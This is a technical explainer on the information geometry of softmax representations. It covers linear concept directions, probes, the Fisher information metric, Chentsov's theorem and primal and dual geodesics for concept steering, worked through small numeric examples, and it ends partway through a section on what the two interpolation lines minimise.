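# The information geometry of softmax outputs, linear concept representations and concept steering

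## What are softmax representations, concept directions, probes and steering?

Many AI systems turn their input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then turn that vector into a set of probabilities, usually with the softmax function. A large language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a model that matches pictures to captions assigns them to pictures. Because the output depends on the vector, researchers have looked for meaning in it, and they have often found that a concept such as gender, or French as opposed to English, corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. If that held in general, one could detect a concept by measuring the vector along its direction, and change the concept by moving the vector along that direction.

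Probing and steering both presuppose a geometry, a rule for how far apart two vectors are. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two vectors that feed a softmax should count as close when they produce similar probabilities, and that the usual rule, Euclidean (straight-line) distance, is wrong for such vectors. Information geometry is the branch of mathematics that studies distances of this kind. They use it to derive dual steering, a method for changing one concept while disturbing the others as little as possible.

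### The softmax formula

Suppose a language model receives the text "He is my". Its layers turn the text into a single vector λ (lambda) with d coordinates, called the representation. For every token y that it could output, the model also stores a fixed vector γ_y (gamma), also with d coordinates, called the unembedding vector of y. Tokens are words or fragments of words, but the examples below need only whole words. Each token's score, or logit, is the inner product λ·γ_y, computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results.

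A score can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. Softmax exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, which makes the results add up to one. As a single formula:

P(y given λ) = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′)

The quantity A is the log-normaliser, and subtracting it in the exponent is the same thing as dividing by the sum. (All logarithms here are natural ones.) When one compares two items, A cancels:

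log [P(y given λ) / P(y′ given λ)] = λ·(γ_y − γ_y′)

So the odds between two words depend only on λ and the difference between their unembedding vectors. Adding the same vector to every γ_y therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Unlike the odds between two items, each probability depends on every item's score, because A contains them all. Raising only the score of "mother" therefore lowers the probability of "friend". Park and colleagues report that the language model they tested has about 262,000 output items, whose probabilities all depend on about 2,000 coordinates. In general, then, no change to λ will adjust a chosen few probabilities and leave the rest exactly the same.

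The formula appears in at least three parts of current AI, of which next-word prediction is the most familiar. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's final step uses this formula, applying a linear map to turn the last vector into scores and then a softmax.

Transformers also use softmax in attention, the mechanism by which one position in a text draws information from other positions. Every position has a query vector and a key vector. The network takes the inner product of one position's query with all the keys, divides by the square root of the number of coordinates (64 in the original model, so it divides by 8), and applies softmax. It uses the results as weights to average another set of vectors. The query after this division corresponds to λ, and the keys correspond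 to the γ_y. The items are positions in the text, so the γ_y change with every input.

The last case is image–text matching. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network converts an image to a vector, and another converts a text to a vector of the same size. The model rescales both vectors to length one and scores a match by their inner product times a learned factor, the temperature. Training applies softmax to these scores in both directions, to pick out the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. With the caption's vector as λ and the images' vectors as the γ_y, the model defines a probability distribution over a collection of images. The vectors must include the temperature for the formula to fit, because it sets how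 sharply the probabilities concentrate on the best match.

### KL divergence

If closeness of representations is to mean closeness of probabilities, one needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x, weighted by P(x) and measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree on every outcome and positive otherwise.

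Suppose there are only two words to choose from, "father" and "mother". If P assigns them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and Q assigns 0.5 to each, then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, which is about 0.368 nats. Reversing the order takes the weights from Q, so D(Q‖P) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log 5, which is about 0.511 nats. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, which would be the same in both directions.

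The gap widens as probabilities approach zero. If P instead gives "father" 0.999 and "mother" 0.001, D(P‖Q) is only about 0.69 nats, while D(Q‖P) is about 2.76. A divergence is large when the second distribution gives almost no probability to something that is common under the first. Putting the original distribution first therefore penalizes an edited model for nearly ruling out words that were common before the edit.

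### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions can encode meaning goes back to word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors that a small neural language model had learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between those for "car" and "cars", and King − Man + Woman gave a vector very near Queen. On 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", this arithmetic gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would succeed in a small fraction of one percent of cases. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea to say that models encode concepts as directions in their representation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*,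 Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term. They distinguish a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The evidence is mixed, even for word vectors. GloVe, a well-known set, scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a larger one.

"Encoded as a direction" can still mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in circulation:

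- the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", all point the same way;
- a linear function of the representation predicts the concept;
- adding a fixed vector to the representation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Predicting with a linear function is probing, and adding a vector is steering. Nothing guarantees in advance that one direction serves for both.

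In the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation, and they consider only binary concepts. Such a concept W has a base value, W = 0, and a target value, W = 1. They write it with an arrow from base to target, as in male ⇒ female. The order determines the sign of the concept's vector, so the vector for female ⇒ male is the opposite of the one for male ⇒ female. Two outputs that differ only in the value of W form a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "father" and "mother". Some concepts can vary independently of each other. Gender and English ⇒ French can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian cannot, because a word changed from English to French can't also be changed from English to Russian.

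Pictures also have counterfactual pairs. For the concept dog ⇒ cat, a photograph of a dog with a bicycle pairs with one of a cat with a bicycle. A photograph that already shows both animals has no partner and counts as neutral for that concept.

The definition is exact, but it doesn't cover every concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no particular word pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) points to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. "Mother" has a counterpart of the other gender, but "dog" has no counterpart that differs only in not being an animal.

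### Probes

A linear probe is a vector β (beta) whose inner product with a representation predicts whether a concept is present. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because they measure it without changing it. In one experiment, they attached probes to a series of layers in the image classifier ResNet-50 and used each one to classify the object in the picture. The error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last layer probed, as the layers rearranged the information into a form that a linear function could use.

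For a binary concept the standard probe is logistic regression. It predicts

P(W = 1 given λ) = σ(β·λ + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the offset b sets where the prediction crosses one half. To fit the probe, we collect representations with known values of W and choose the β and b that make those values most probable.

Taking the difference of means requires less computation. This method subtracts the average representation of contexts such as "He is the" from the average representation of contexts such as "She is the". The resulting vector often separates the two groups well enough to work as a probe, but it is constructed as a displacement from one average to the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that a probe is instead a function that takes in a vector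 and returns a number, even if a computer stores both as arrays of the same length.

A probe's quality also depends on its examples. Park and colleagues observe that if French text in the data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also partly capture gender. In their 2026 paper on softmax, they leave open how best to find a probe, and instead assume one is available and study how to use it.

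### Steering and side effects

Steering means changing a representation in the middle of a computation, so that the model's output exhibits a concept which it would otherwise have lacked. The model's weights stay as they are. The common recipe is to add a multiple of the probe, or of some other fixed concept vector, to the representation:

λ_t = λ_0 + tβ, with t > 0

This is Euclidean steering. The inner product of β with the new representation is β·λ_0 + t(β·β). Because β·β is positive, the inner product increases linearly with t, and the probe's predicted probability of W = 1 approaches one. If the probe stays accurate as t increases, the target concept changes too.

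That argument does not cover the rest of the output. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" probability 0.72, "mother" 0.08 and "friend" 0.20, and someone wants to make "mother" as likely as "father". "Friend" carries no gender, so its probability should not change. A clean edit therefore moves 0.32 from "father" to "mother", giving 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. An edit that gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 would also pass a test that compared only "father" and "mother", but it triples the probability of "friend". A side effect is an unintended change like this in a part of the output distribution other than the target concept.

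*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) imposes the corresponding requirement on an ideal concept vector, that adding it leaves the probability of any other attribute unchanged. To measure departures from this ideal, Park and colleagues factor out the steered concept by merging each counterfactual pair into one item that represents what its two members share. They keep the neutral items as they are and call the result the off-target distribution. In the example, "father" and "mother" merge into "parent", so the off-target distribution starts at 0.80 for "parent" and 0.20 for "friend". The clean edit leaves these probabilities unchanged. The other edit changes them to 0.40 and 0.60, a KL divergence of about 0.335 nats from the original. Explaining why adding a probe tends to cause such unwanted changes requires looking at the geometry of the softmax.

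### A model with three words

The example is small enough to work out in full. Give the three words unembedding vectors with two coordinates each: father (−1, 0), mother (1, 0) and friend (2, 1). The starting probabilities then determine λ. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are λ·(2, 0), or twice the first coordinate of λ, and they must equal log(0.08/0.72), about −2.197. So the first coordinate is about −1.099. The log-odds of "friend" against "father" are λ·(3, 1) and must equal log(0.20/0.72), about −1.281, which makes the second coordinate about 2.015. The representation is therefore λ ≈ (−1.099, 2.015), and the softmax formula gives back the probabilities:

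| Word | Unembedding vector | Score | Exponential of score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | (−1, 0) | 1.099 | 3.000 | 0.72 |
| mother | (1, 0) | −1.099 | 0.333 | 0.08 |
| friend | (2, 1) | −0.182 | 0.833 | 0.20 |

The exponentials add up to 4.167, so A(λ) is log 4.167, about 1.427.

For the concept male ⇒ female, we steer the female share of the pair, P(mother) / (P(father) + P(mother)), which starts at 0.08/0.80 = 0.1. The log-odds of mother over father are λ·(γ_mother − γ_father), so a probe with β = γ_mother − γ_father = (2, 0) and offset b = 0 predicts this share exactly for every λ, without fitting. At the start, β·λ is about −2.197, and σ(−2.197) = 0.1. Since the probe has no error in this toy model, any side effect of steering must have another cause.

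Park and colleagues proved more generally that if the differences within all the pairs of a concept point in one direction, then the log-odds within each pair are linear in λ along that direction. But if a concept has more than one pair, as in real vocabularies, the differences may have different lengths, so the same push along that direction can change the log-odds between "king" and "queen" more than those between "roi" and "reine".

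The probe in the toy model depends only on the first coordinate of λ. When that coordinate is zero, "father" and "mother" are equally likely, whatever the second coordinate is. But the probability of "friend" varies from nearly zero to nearly one as the second coordinate changes, so a target value for the probe does not by itself determine which representation to steer to.

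## Why is the Fisher information metric the natural measure of distance between representations?

The obvious representation to steer to is the one nearest the starting representation among those that give the probe its target value, but which one is nearest depends on how we measure distance. Park and colleagues use the KL divergence between the output distributions. This divergence has a simple form as a function of λ, and for small steps it reduces to a squared length computed with a matrix H, the Fisher information metric.

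### From the log-normaliser to the metric

The derivation needs only the log-normaliser, A(λ) = log Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y). Differentiating it with respect to λ brings down a factor γ_y from each exponential and divides by the sum of all of them, so every γ_y ends up multiplied by its own softmax probability:

∇A(λ) = Σ_y P(y given λ) γ_y = φ(λ)

The gradient of A is therefore the average unembedding vector under the current probabilities. (This average, φ, can also serve as a second set of coordinates for the same distribution.)

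The second derivative describes how φ changes as λ moves. The probability of item y changes at the rate P(y given λ)(γ_y − φ), so an item gains if its vector lies further along the direction of movement than the average does, and loses otherwise. Putting this rate into the formula for φ gives

∇²A(λ) = Σ_y P(y given λ) (γ_y − φ)(γ_y − φ)ᵀ = Cov(γ given λ) = H(λ)

H is the d × d covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors when items are drawn with their current probabilities. It is also the Fisher information matrix, which is defined for any family of distributions with adjustable parameters. The definition multiplies the gradient of each outcome's log-probability by its transpose and averages the result over outcomes. For softmax, the gradient of log P(y given λ) is γ_y − φ, so this average is H. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives it in the form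 Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors and p is the vector of probabilities.

Now take two representations, λ and λ′. The log-probabilities that they give to item y differ by (λ − λ′)·γ_y − A(λ) + A(λ′). KL divergence is the average of this difference under the first distribution, and averaging replaces γ_y with φ(λ):

D(P_λ‖P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ)

Since φ(λ) is the gradient of A at λ, the right-hand side is the height of A at λ′ above its tangent plane at λ. This height is never negative because A is convex, and it is called the Bregman divergence of A.

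Close to the point of contact, the height of a smooth function above its tangent plane is half its second derivative times the square of the step. For a small step δ this means

D(P_λ‖P_λ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

with an error that shrinks as the cube of the step's length. Swapping the two distributions changes only that error. KL divergence is lopsided in general, but over short steps it behaves like half of an ordinary squared distance.

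The step δ changes the logit of each item y by γ_y·δ, and δᵀHδ is also the variance of that change under the current probabilities. If a step raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the softmax probabilities don't change. A large change to the logit of a very improbable word adds little to the variance. Park and colleagues make a related point about steering research, including their own earlier papers, that judged an edit by differences between logits. They note that the probabilities of two words can change even when the difference between their logits stays fixed.

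### Equal steps with unequal effects

The three-word model starts with probabilities of 0.72 for "father", 0.08 for "mother" and 0.20 for "friend", whose unembedding vectors are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Their probability-weighted average is φ = (−0.24, 0.20). The variance of the first coordinate is 1.6 − 0.24² = 1.5424, the variance of the second is 0.20 − 0.20² = 0.16, and their covariance is 0.40 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.448. So H has diagonal entries 1.5424 and 0.16, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.448.

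The table lists four steps, each of Euclidean length 0.1. The first two follow the coordinate axes, and the other two follow the directions in which H is largest and smallest.

| Step δ | Logit changes (father, mother, friend) | ½ δᵀHδ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | −0.100, +0.100, +0.200 | 0.00771 | 0.00805 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0, 0, +0.100 | 0.00080 | 0.00082 |
| (0.0959, 0.0284) | −0.096, +0.096, +0.220 | 0.00837 | 0.00877 |
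| (−0.0284, 0.0959) | +0.028, −0.028, +0.039 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |

The Fisher information metric gives a value about 61 times as large for the third step as for the fourth. The fourth step's value is small because the step raises the logits of "father" and "friend" by nearly the same amount, and those two words hold 92% of the probability. Only "mother" falls relative to the rest, and it has little probability to lose. In Euclidean distance, all four representations are equally far from the start. Mabrok likewise observes that in language models generally, vectors that are close in Euclidean distance can give very different token distributions, and vectors that are far apart can give similar ones.

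The formula is accurate only for small steps. For a step of length 1 along the first coordinate, ½ δᵀHδ gives 0.771 in either direction, but the exact divergence is 0.913 in the positive direction and 0.460 in the negative. Measuring a longer move requires recomputing H along the way, because H depends on the probabilities, which change during the move. If "father" had probability 0.998 and the other two words 0.001 each, the first entry of H would fall from 1.5424 to about 0.013, and the local formula would give a divergence for the short step (0.1, 0) roughly 119 times smaller than at the start.

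### Changing coordinates without changing outputs

So H measures changes in the output. The first reason to call it natural is that Euclidean distance depends partly on how the model happens to store its vectors.

Suppose we replace every representation λ by Mλ and every unembedding vector γ_y by (M⁻¹)ᵀγ_y, where M is any invertible d by d matrix. The two changes cancel in the inner product, so every logit and probability stays the same, and nobody could distinguish the two versions by their outputs alone. In the three-word model, for example, if M stretches the second coordinate of λ tenfold, the second coordinate of each unembedding vector shrinks tenfold, and "friend" moves from (2, 1) to (2, 0.1).

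Euclidean geometry distinguishes the two versions of the model, even though they behave identically on every input. The steps (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) had equal lengths, but the stretch turns them into (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), so the second is now ten times as long as the first. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) were at right angles, but after the stretch the angle between them is about 169 degrees. Choosing the nearest representation by Euclidean distance would therefore give different results in the two versions.

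The Fisher metric H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, so when they change it becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀHM⁻¹, and the M in the new step cancels the M⁻¹ in the new matrix. In the example, its lower diagonal entry drops from 0.16 to 0.0016. The KL divergence for the stretched step (0, 1) is then approximately ½ × 0.0016 = 0.0008, the same value as for (0, 0.1) before the change.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, applies this argument to hidden layers as well, where the later layers can undo an invertible change of coordinates. He also points out that any metric is consistent under a change of coordinates if one transforms it along with them, so consistency cannot single out H. The plain covariance of all the unembedding vectors, with every word counted equally, would also be consistent, although it ignores which words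 are likely in the present context. The argument removes the presumption in favour of Euclidean distance but does not determine which metric should replace it.

### Chentsov's theorem

The second argument is a uniqueness theorem, which the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved in 1972. It is easiest to state for the probabilities themselves. If a small step changes the probability of item y by u_y, then

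δᵀHδ = Σ_y u_y² / P(y given λ)

so the Fisher metric is a sum of squared changes in probability, each divided by the probability that it changes.

Suppose the vocabulary had two tokens for "friend", one capitalized and one not, and the model split the word's probability between them in the ratio 1 to 3 in every context. The capitalization would then carry no information about λ. A sufficient statistic is a function of the outcome that discards only such uninformative detail, as "which word, ignoring capitals" does here. It seems reasonable to require that merging or splitting such tokens not change distances.

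The Fisher metric meets this requirement. Moving 0.01 of probability from "father" to "friend" has a squared Fisher length of 0.01²/0.72 + 0.01²/0.20, about 0.00064. After the split, the two tokens for "friend" have probabilities 0.15 and 0.05 and gain 0.0075 and 0.0025. Their terms are 0.000375 and 0.000125, which add up to 0.0005, the same as 0.01²/0.20 before the split. The split lowers the ordinary sum of squared changes from 0.0002 to 0.0001625, so that measure does not meet the requirement.

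Chentsov's original theorem, as stated in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017), shows that the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric, up to a constant factor, that is defined on all statistical models with finitely many outcomes and is invariant under all sufficient statistics. A Riemannian metric assigns an inner product to small steps at each point and varies smoothly from point to point.

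Picozzi sketches the proof, which can be illustrated with the three-word model. The proof starts with a uniform distribution over n outcomes. Relabelling the outcomes must not matter, so the squared length of a small change must be a constant times the sum of the squared changes in probability. Splitting each outcome into k equal parts gives a uniform distribution over kn outcomes. This split must preserve lengths, so the constant for kn is k times the constant for n, which makes the constant proportional to the number of outcomes. In the three-word model, the probabilities 0.72, 0.08 and 0.20 equal 18/25, 2/25 and 5/25. Splitting "father" into 18 equal parts, "mother" into 2 and "friend" into 5 therefore produces a uniform distribution over 25 outcomes, where the metric is already fixed. Translating back to the three words gives u²/0.72 + u²/0.08 + u²/0.20, where u in each term is the change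 in that word's probability. The same procedure works for any fractions, and continuity extends the result to the remaining distributions.

The requirement can also be stated in terms of lost information. Lê (2013), in *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric*, requires that processing the outcomes never increase a distance, and that it preserve the distance if no relevant information is lost. For example, merging "father" and "mother" into "parent" hides any shift of probability between the two, so the length of that shift falls to zero. For finite sets of outcomes, the condition that distances never grow is enough on its own to single out the Fisher metric. Lê extends this version to much more general outcome spaces by adding a continuity condition.

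Language models fit the theorem's basic setting because their vocabulary is finite and softmax gives every token a positive probability. However, the theorem constrains a rule that covers every finite model at once, and Dowty notes that results of this type don't rule out some other natural metric on one particular family. His own version largely addresses this limitation for exponential families, which include softmax distributions with fixed unembedding vectors. It needs a metric only on the family itself and on families derived from it by repeated independent draws. He assumes that n independent draws multiply squared lengths by n, and that summarizing the draws by the average of their unembedding vectors changes nothing. With a mild continuity condition, the central limit theorem then leads to the Fisher metric again. The unembedding vectors must also not all lie in one hyperplane (a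 flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole), a condition that also matters in practice.

### Where H vanishes, and where a constant metric would do

If all the unembedding vectors lie in a hyperplane, moving λ at right angles to it changes every logit equally and so changes no probability. H is then degenerate, meaning that it assigns zero length to a nonzero change in λ. This would happen if we removed "friend" from the three-word model, because "father" and "mother" differ only in the first coordinate, so the second coordinate of λ would no longer affect the probabilities. More generally, as Mabrok notes, the rank of H (the number of independent directions it can measure) is at most d and at most one less than the number of items.

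That bound is not a problem for a language model, which has far more tokens than coordinates. In practice, problems arise when the model's predictions are confident. Park and colleagues give the example of a representation that assigns probability only to words such as "father" and "uncle". The covariance then reflects variation among those few words but almost none in the direction from "father" to "mother". H is not strictly degenerate here, because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, but it may be numerically indistinguishable from a degenerate matrix. The local formula can also mislead, because it assigns almost no distance to a step toward "mother", even though a long enough step in that direction would change the output completely. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) avoids the problem by assuming that every token has a positive probability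 and, near the boundary, at least some fixed minimum.

A constant metric would be easier to work with, but for a softmax over finitely many items, no single matrix can exactly replace H unless all the unembedding vectors coincide. H is constant only if A is a quadratic function. A always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus the logarithm of the number of items, so far from the origin it grows at most in proportion to distance. A quadratic function with any curvature would eventually exceed that bound.

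*Attention Implements the Fisher Geometry of Exponential Families* (ICML 2026) gives a matching result for attention. It considers the problem of inferring a hidden category from noisy evidence. When the noise comes from an exponential family, a single attention head can compute the exact Bayesian probabilities of the categories. The log-likelihood is minus a Bregman divergence, apart from terms that do not affect the comparison between categories. One quadratic metric works for the whole problem exactly when the function behind that divergence is quadratic, and Gaussian noise is the standard example. With other kinds of noise the curvature varies, so the paper constructs several heads that each use a metric suited to one region. The theorems cover only finitely many categories, and the paper presents its predictions for large trained transformers as hypotheses to test. *Fisher-Rao Geodesic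 Attention* (2026) identifies the same flat case, a family of Gaussians with different means and the same fixed spread.

In a language model, a constant matrix can at best approximate the Fisher information metric, and the approximation is good only in a region where the probabilities hardly change.

### Two measurements on language models

Picozzi checked the quadratic formula on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He made small changes to the internal vector a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. Because these vectors do not enter the softmax directly, he carried H back through the later layers. He computed the metric before each intervention, used it to predict the KL divergence without fitting any constant, and then measured the actual divergence. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured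 to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

The formula must hold for small enough steps, by calculus. The experiment shows that one can compute the metric accurately for real networks, and that some steps are small enough for the approximation to hold but large enough to measure. It is not evidence about whether KL divergence is the right quantity to predict.

His other measurement compares models with one another. It uses the fact that replacing each probability with its square root turns every distribution into a point on a sphere of radius one, where Fisher length is twice ordinary length. The distance between two distributions P and Q, measured through the space of all distributions, is therefore 2 arccos Σ_y √(P(y)Q(y)). It is zero for identical distributions and π for two that share no outcomes. In the three-word model, the clean edit from (0.72, 0.08, 0.20)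 to (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) covers a distance of about 0.83.

Picozzi gave 200 Wikipedia passages to ten independently trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and two other kinds of network. For each model, he computed the distance between its next-token distributions for every pair of passages. He then measured how similarly two models ranked those pairs from near to far, which requires no shared vocabulary or matching of coordinates. The average rank correlation was 0.88. When he used the cosine of the angle between internal vectors instead, the correlation was 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for the last layer.

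Differences in vocabulary do not explain the agreement. Picozzi converted the predictions of eight of the models into probabilities for the first byte of the following text, so that all eight had the same set of possible outputs. The average agreement between these models was 0.90 before the conversion and 0.91 after it. The agreement also barely changed when he controlled for similarities in spelling between the passages and for what simple word-sequence statistics would predict.

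This result fits the argument from coordinates. Two models can behave similarly but store that behaviour in differently stretched spaces, and the stretching affects the cosine between internal vectors. But much of the result is to be expected, because all ten models learned to predict similar text, and Picozzi derives the convergence of their output geometries from the accuracy of their predictions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the Fisher metric, because it tests only one distance between outputs against one distance between activations. Another distance between probability distributions might have produced an equally high correlation.

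### What "natural" takes for granted

This argument assumes that a representation matters only through the next-token probabilities it produces. That is reasonable for the vector that enters the softmax, since the model uses it to compute those probabilities, but the vector can hold other information. Zhang discusses speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens at once. Methods such as EAGLE draft from the final hidden state, and their success suggests that it contains information about tokens beyond the next one. A metric based on next-token probabilities gives no weight to that information unless it also affects those probabilities.

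The other assumption, that KL divergence weighs changes in probability properly, gets some support from how language models are trained. They learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. Zhang restates the classical result that this amounts to minimizing the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. A distance based on KL therefore has the same units as the training loss. For very small steps, any other smooth divergence that never increases when outcomes are merged must also reduce to a multiple of the same H, by the uniqueness result for finite sets. The choice of KL, and of which distribution to put first, begins to matter as the steps get longer.

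KL divergence also doesn't depend on what words mean. If "dad" and "volcano" were equally probable after "He is my", moving a little probability from "father" to either would produce the same divergence. Chentsov's theorem can't solve this problem, because it assumes that relabelling the outcomes makes no difference. Picozzi acknowledges this and says that when probability moves between separate sets of words, we also need a measure of how far apart the words are.

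Rare words are another difficulty, because even a large relative change in their probability counts as a small distance. Doubling a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, while scaling down all the others proportionally, gives a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats, roughly the same as moving the probability of heads in a coin flip from 50% to 51.2%. That seems reasonable for an ordinary synonym, but someone steering a model might want the same change to count for much more when the word is a slur or part of a dangerous instruction.

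## What does a straight line between two representations mean?

The Fisher information metric gives the length of a short step, but for representations that are far apart, we also have to choose a path between them. Which path is straight depends on the coordinates. A softmax distribution can be described by either the representation λ or the average unembedding vector φ, and a straight line in φ generally passes through different distributions from a straight line in λ with the same endpoints.

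### Two sets of coordinates

The representation λ is the primal coordinate of its distribution, and φ(λ) = E[γ given λ] = ∇A(λ) is the dual coordinate. In a three-word vocabulary with the vectors Paris (−1, 0), Berlin (1, 0) and "the" (0, 1), the first coordinate of φ is P(Berlin) − P(Paris) and the second is P(the). A context that gives the three words probabilities 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20 has λ ≈ (−2.185, 0.811) and φ = (−0.78, 0.20).

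Going back is easy here, because φ and the requirement that probabilities add up to one determine all three probabilities, and their log-odds determine λ. With a large vocabulary one has to search for the λ that attains the maximum in

A*(φ) = max_λ [λ·φ − A(λ)]

The gradient of the bracket is φ − φ(λ), which is zero exactly when λ has the required dual coordinate. A* is the convex conjugate of A, and its gradient is the map from φ back to λ. A* is also minus the entropy of the distribution, which follows from averaging log P(y given λ) = λ·γ_y − A(λ) over y.

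Dual coordinates correspond to a unique λ when A is strictly convex, which for softmax means that the unembedding vectors don't all lie in one hyperplane. Nielsen (2026) warns in *Bregman Power Divergences* that, in general, strict convexity does not guarantee that the set of dual coordinates is convex. The gradient must also grow without limit towards any boundary of the domain. Softmax meets this condition because λ can be any vector, so the domain has no boundary.

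The dual coordinate φ, however, is a weighted average of the γ_y, so it must lie in their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In the example, the hull is the triangle with the three words at its corners. Softmax gives every word a positive probability, so φ never reaches the edge of the triangle, but it can come arbitrarily close. Every point inside is the dual coordinate of some λ, by a general result that *Exponential Series Approaches for Nonparametric Graphical Models* (2015) states for exponential families.

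The segment between two points in a convex hull stays inside the hull, so interpolating in φ always gives valid distributions. If the line continues past those points, it can leave the hull, which can happen when steering moves φ along a probe.

### Two kinds of straight line

For endpoints λ_0 and λ_1 and t between 0 and 1, the two lines are

- primal: λ_t = (1 − t)λ_0 + tλ_1
- dual: φ_t = (1 − t)φ(λ_0) + tφ(λ_1)

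Park and colleagues use the standard names, e-geodesic ("exponential") for the primal line and m-geodesic ("mixture") for the dual line. On the primal line, every item's score changes at a constant rate, so its probability is proportional to P_0(y)^(1−t) P_1(y)^t, where P_0 and P_1 are the distributions at the endpoints. At the midpoint, this is the geometric mean of the item's two endpoint probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all items sum to one. On the dual line, the average vector changes at a constant rate. The probabilities do too when there are only three items in two dimensions.

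The second context swaps the probabilities of the two capitals, so the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Its coordinates are λ ≈ (2.185, 0.811) and φ = (0.78, 0.20). Halfway along the primal line, λ is (0, 0.811) and the probabilities are about 0.235, 0.235 and 0.529. Halfway along the dual line, φ is (0, 0.20) and the probabilities are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

Each line is curved in the other's coordinates. On the primal line, the second coordinate of φ, which is the probability of "the", rises from 0.20 to 0.529 and falls back. On the dual line, it stays at 0.20, while the second coordinate of λ falls from 0.811 to −0.693 and rises back. The lines can follow different paths only if the vocabulary has at least three words. If it held only "Paris" and "Berlin", both lines would pass through the same distributions and could differ only in how fast they did so.

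H is not constant for softmax. If it were, φ would be a linear function of λ plus a constant, and the two lines would coincide. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) describes ordinary Euclidean geometry as the case where the function corresponding to A is half the squared length of its argument, which makes λ and φ equal.

Neither line is the shortest path under the Fisher metric. For three words in two dimensions, the shortest path is an arc of a great circle on the sphere of square-root probabilities. Averaging the endpoints' square-root probabilities, squaring the results and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the arc's midpoint, about (0.355, 0.355, 0.290). The arc has Fisher length 2.37, compared with 2.41 for the dual line and 2.59 for the primal line. In a real model, the shortest path must also stay among the distributions that the softmax can produce, so Mabrok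 gives the great-circle distance only as a lower bound. He also shows that a straight line in λ approximates the shortest path well when the endpoints are close together, but may not when they are far apart.

In information geometry, a geodesic is a curve whose direction never changes, and it need not be the shortest route. Whether the direction changes depends on a rule for comparing directions at different points, called a connection. The primal and dual lines are geodesics of two different connections. According to *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018), the connection behind shortest paths is the average of those two. Averaging the connections doesn't average the midpoints. The word "the" has probability 0.290 at the shortest-path midpoint, while the average of its probabilities at the other two midpoints (0.529 and 0.20) is about 0.365.

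### What the lines minimise

Park and colleagues characterise both lines by KL divergence, in their Proposition 2.1. The primal point λ_t minimises

(1 − t) D(P_λ‖P_λ_0) + t D(P_λ‖P_λ_1)

over all λ, and the dual point φ_t belongs to the λ that minimises

(1 − t) D(P_λ_0‖P_λ) + t D(P_λ_1‖P_λ)

The first sum uses reverse KL, with the interpolated distribution in first place. The second uses forward KL, with the endpoints in first place.

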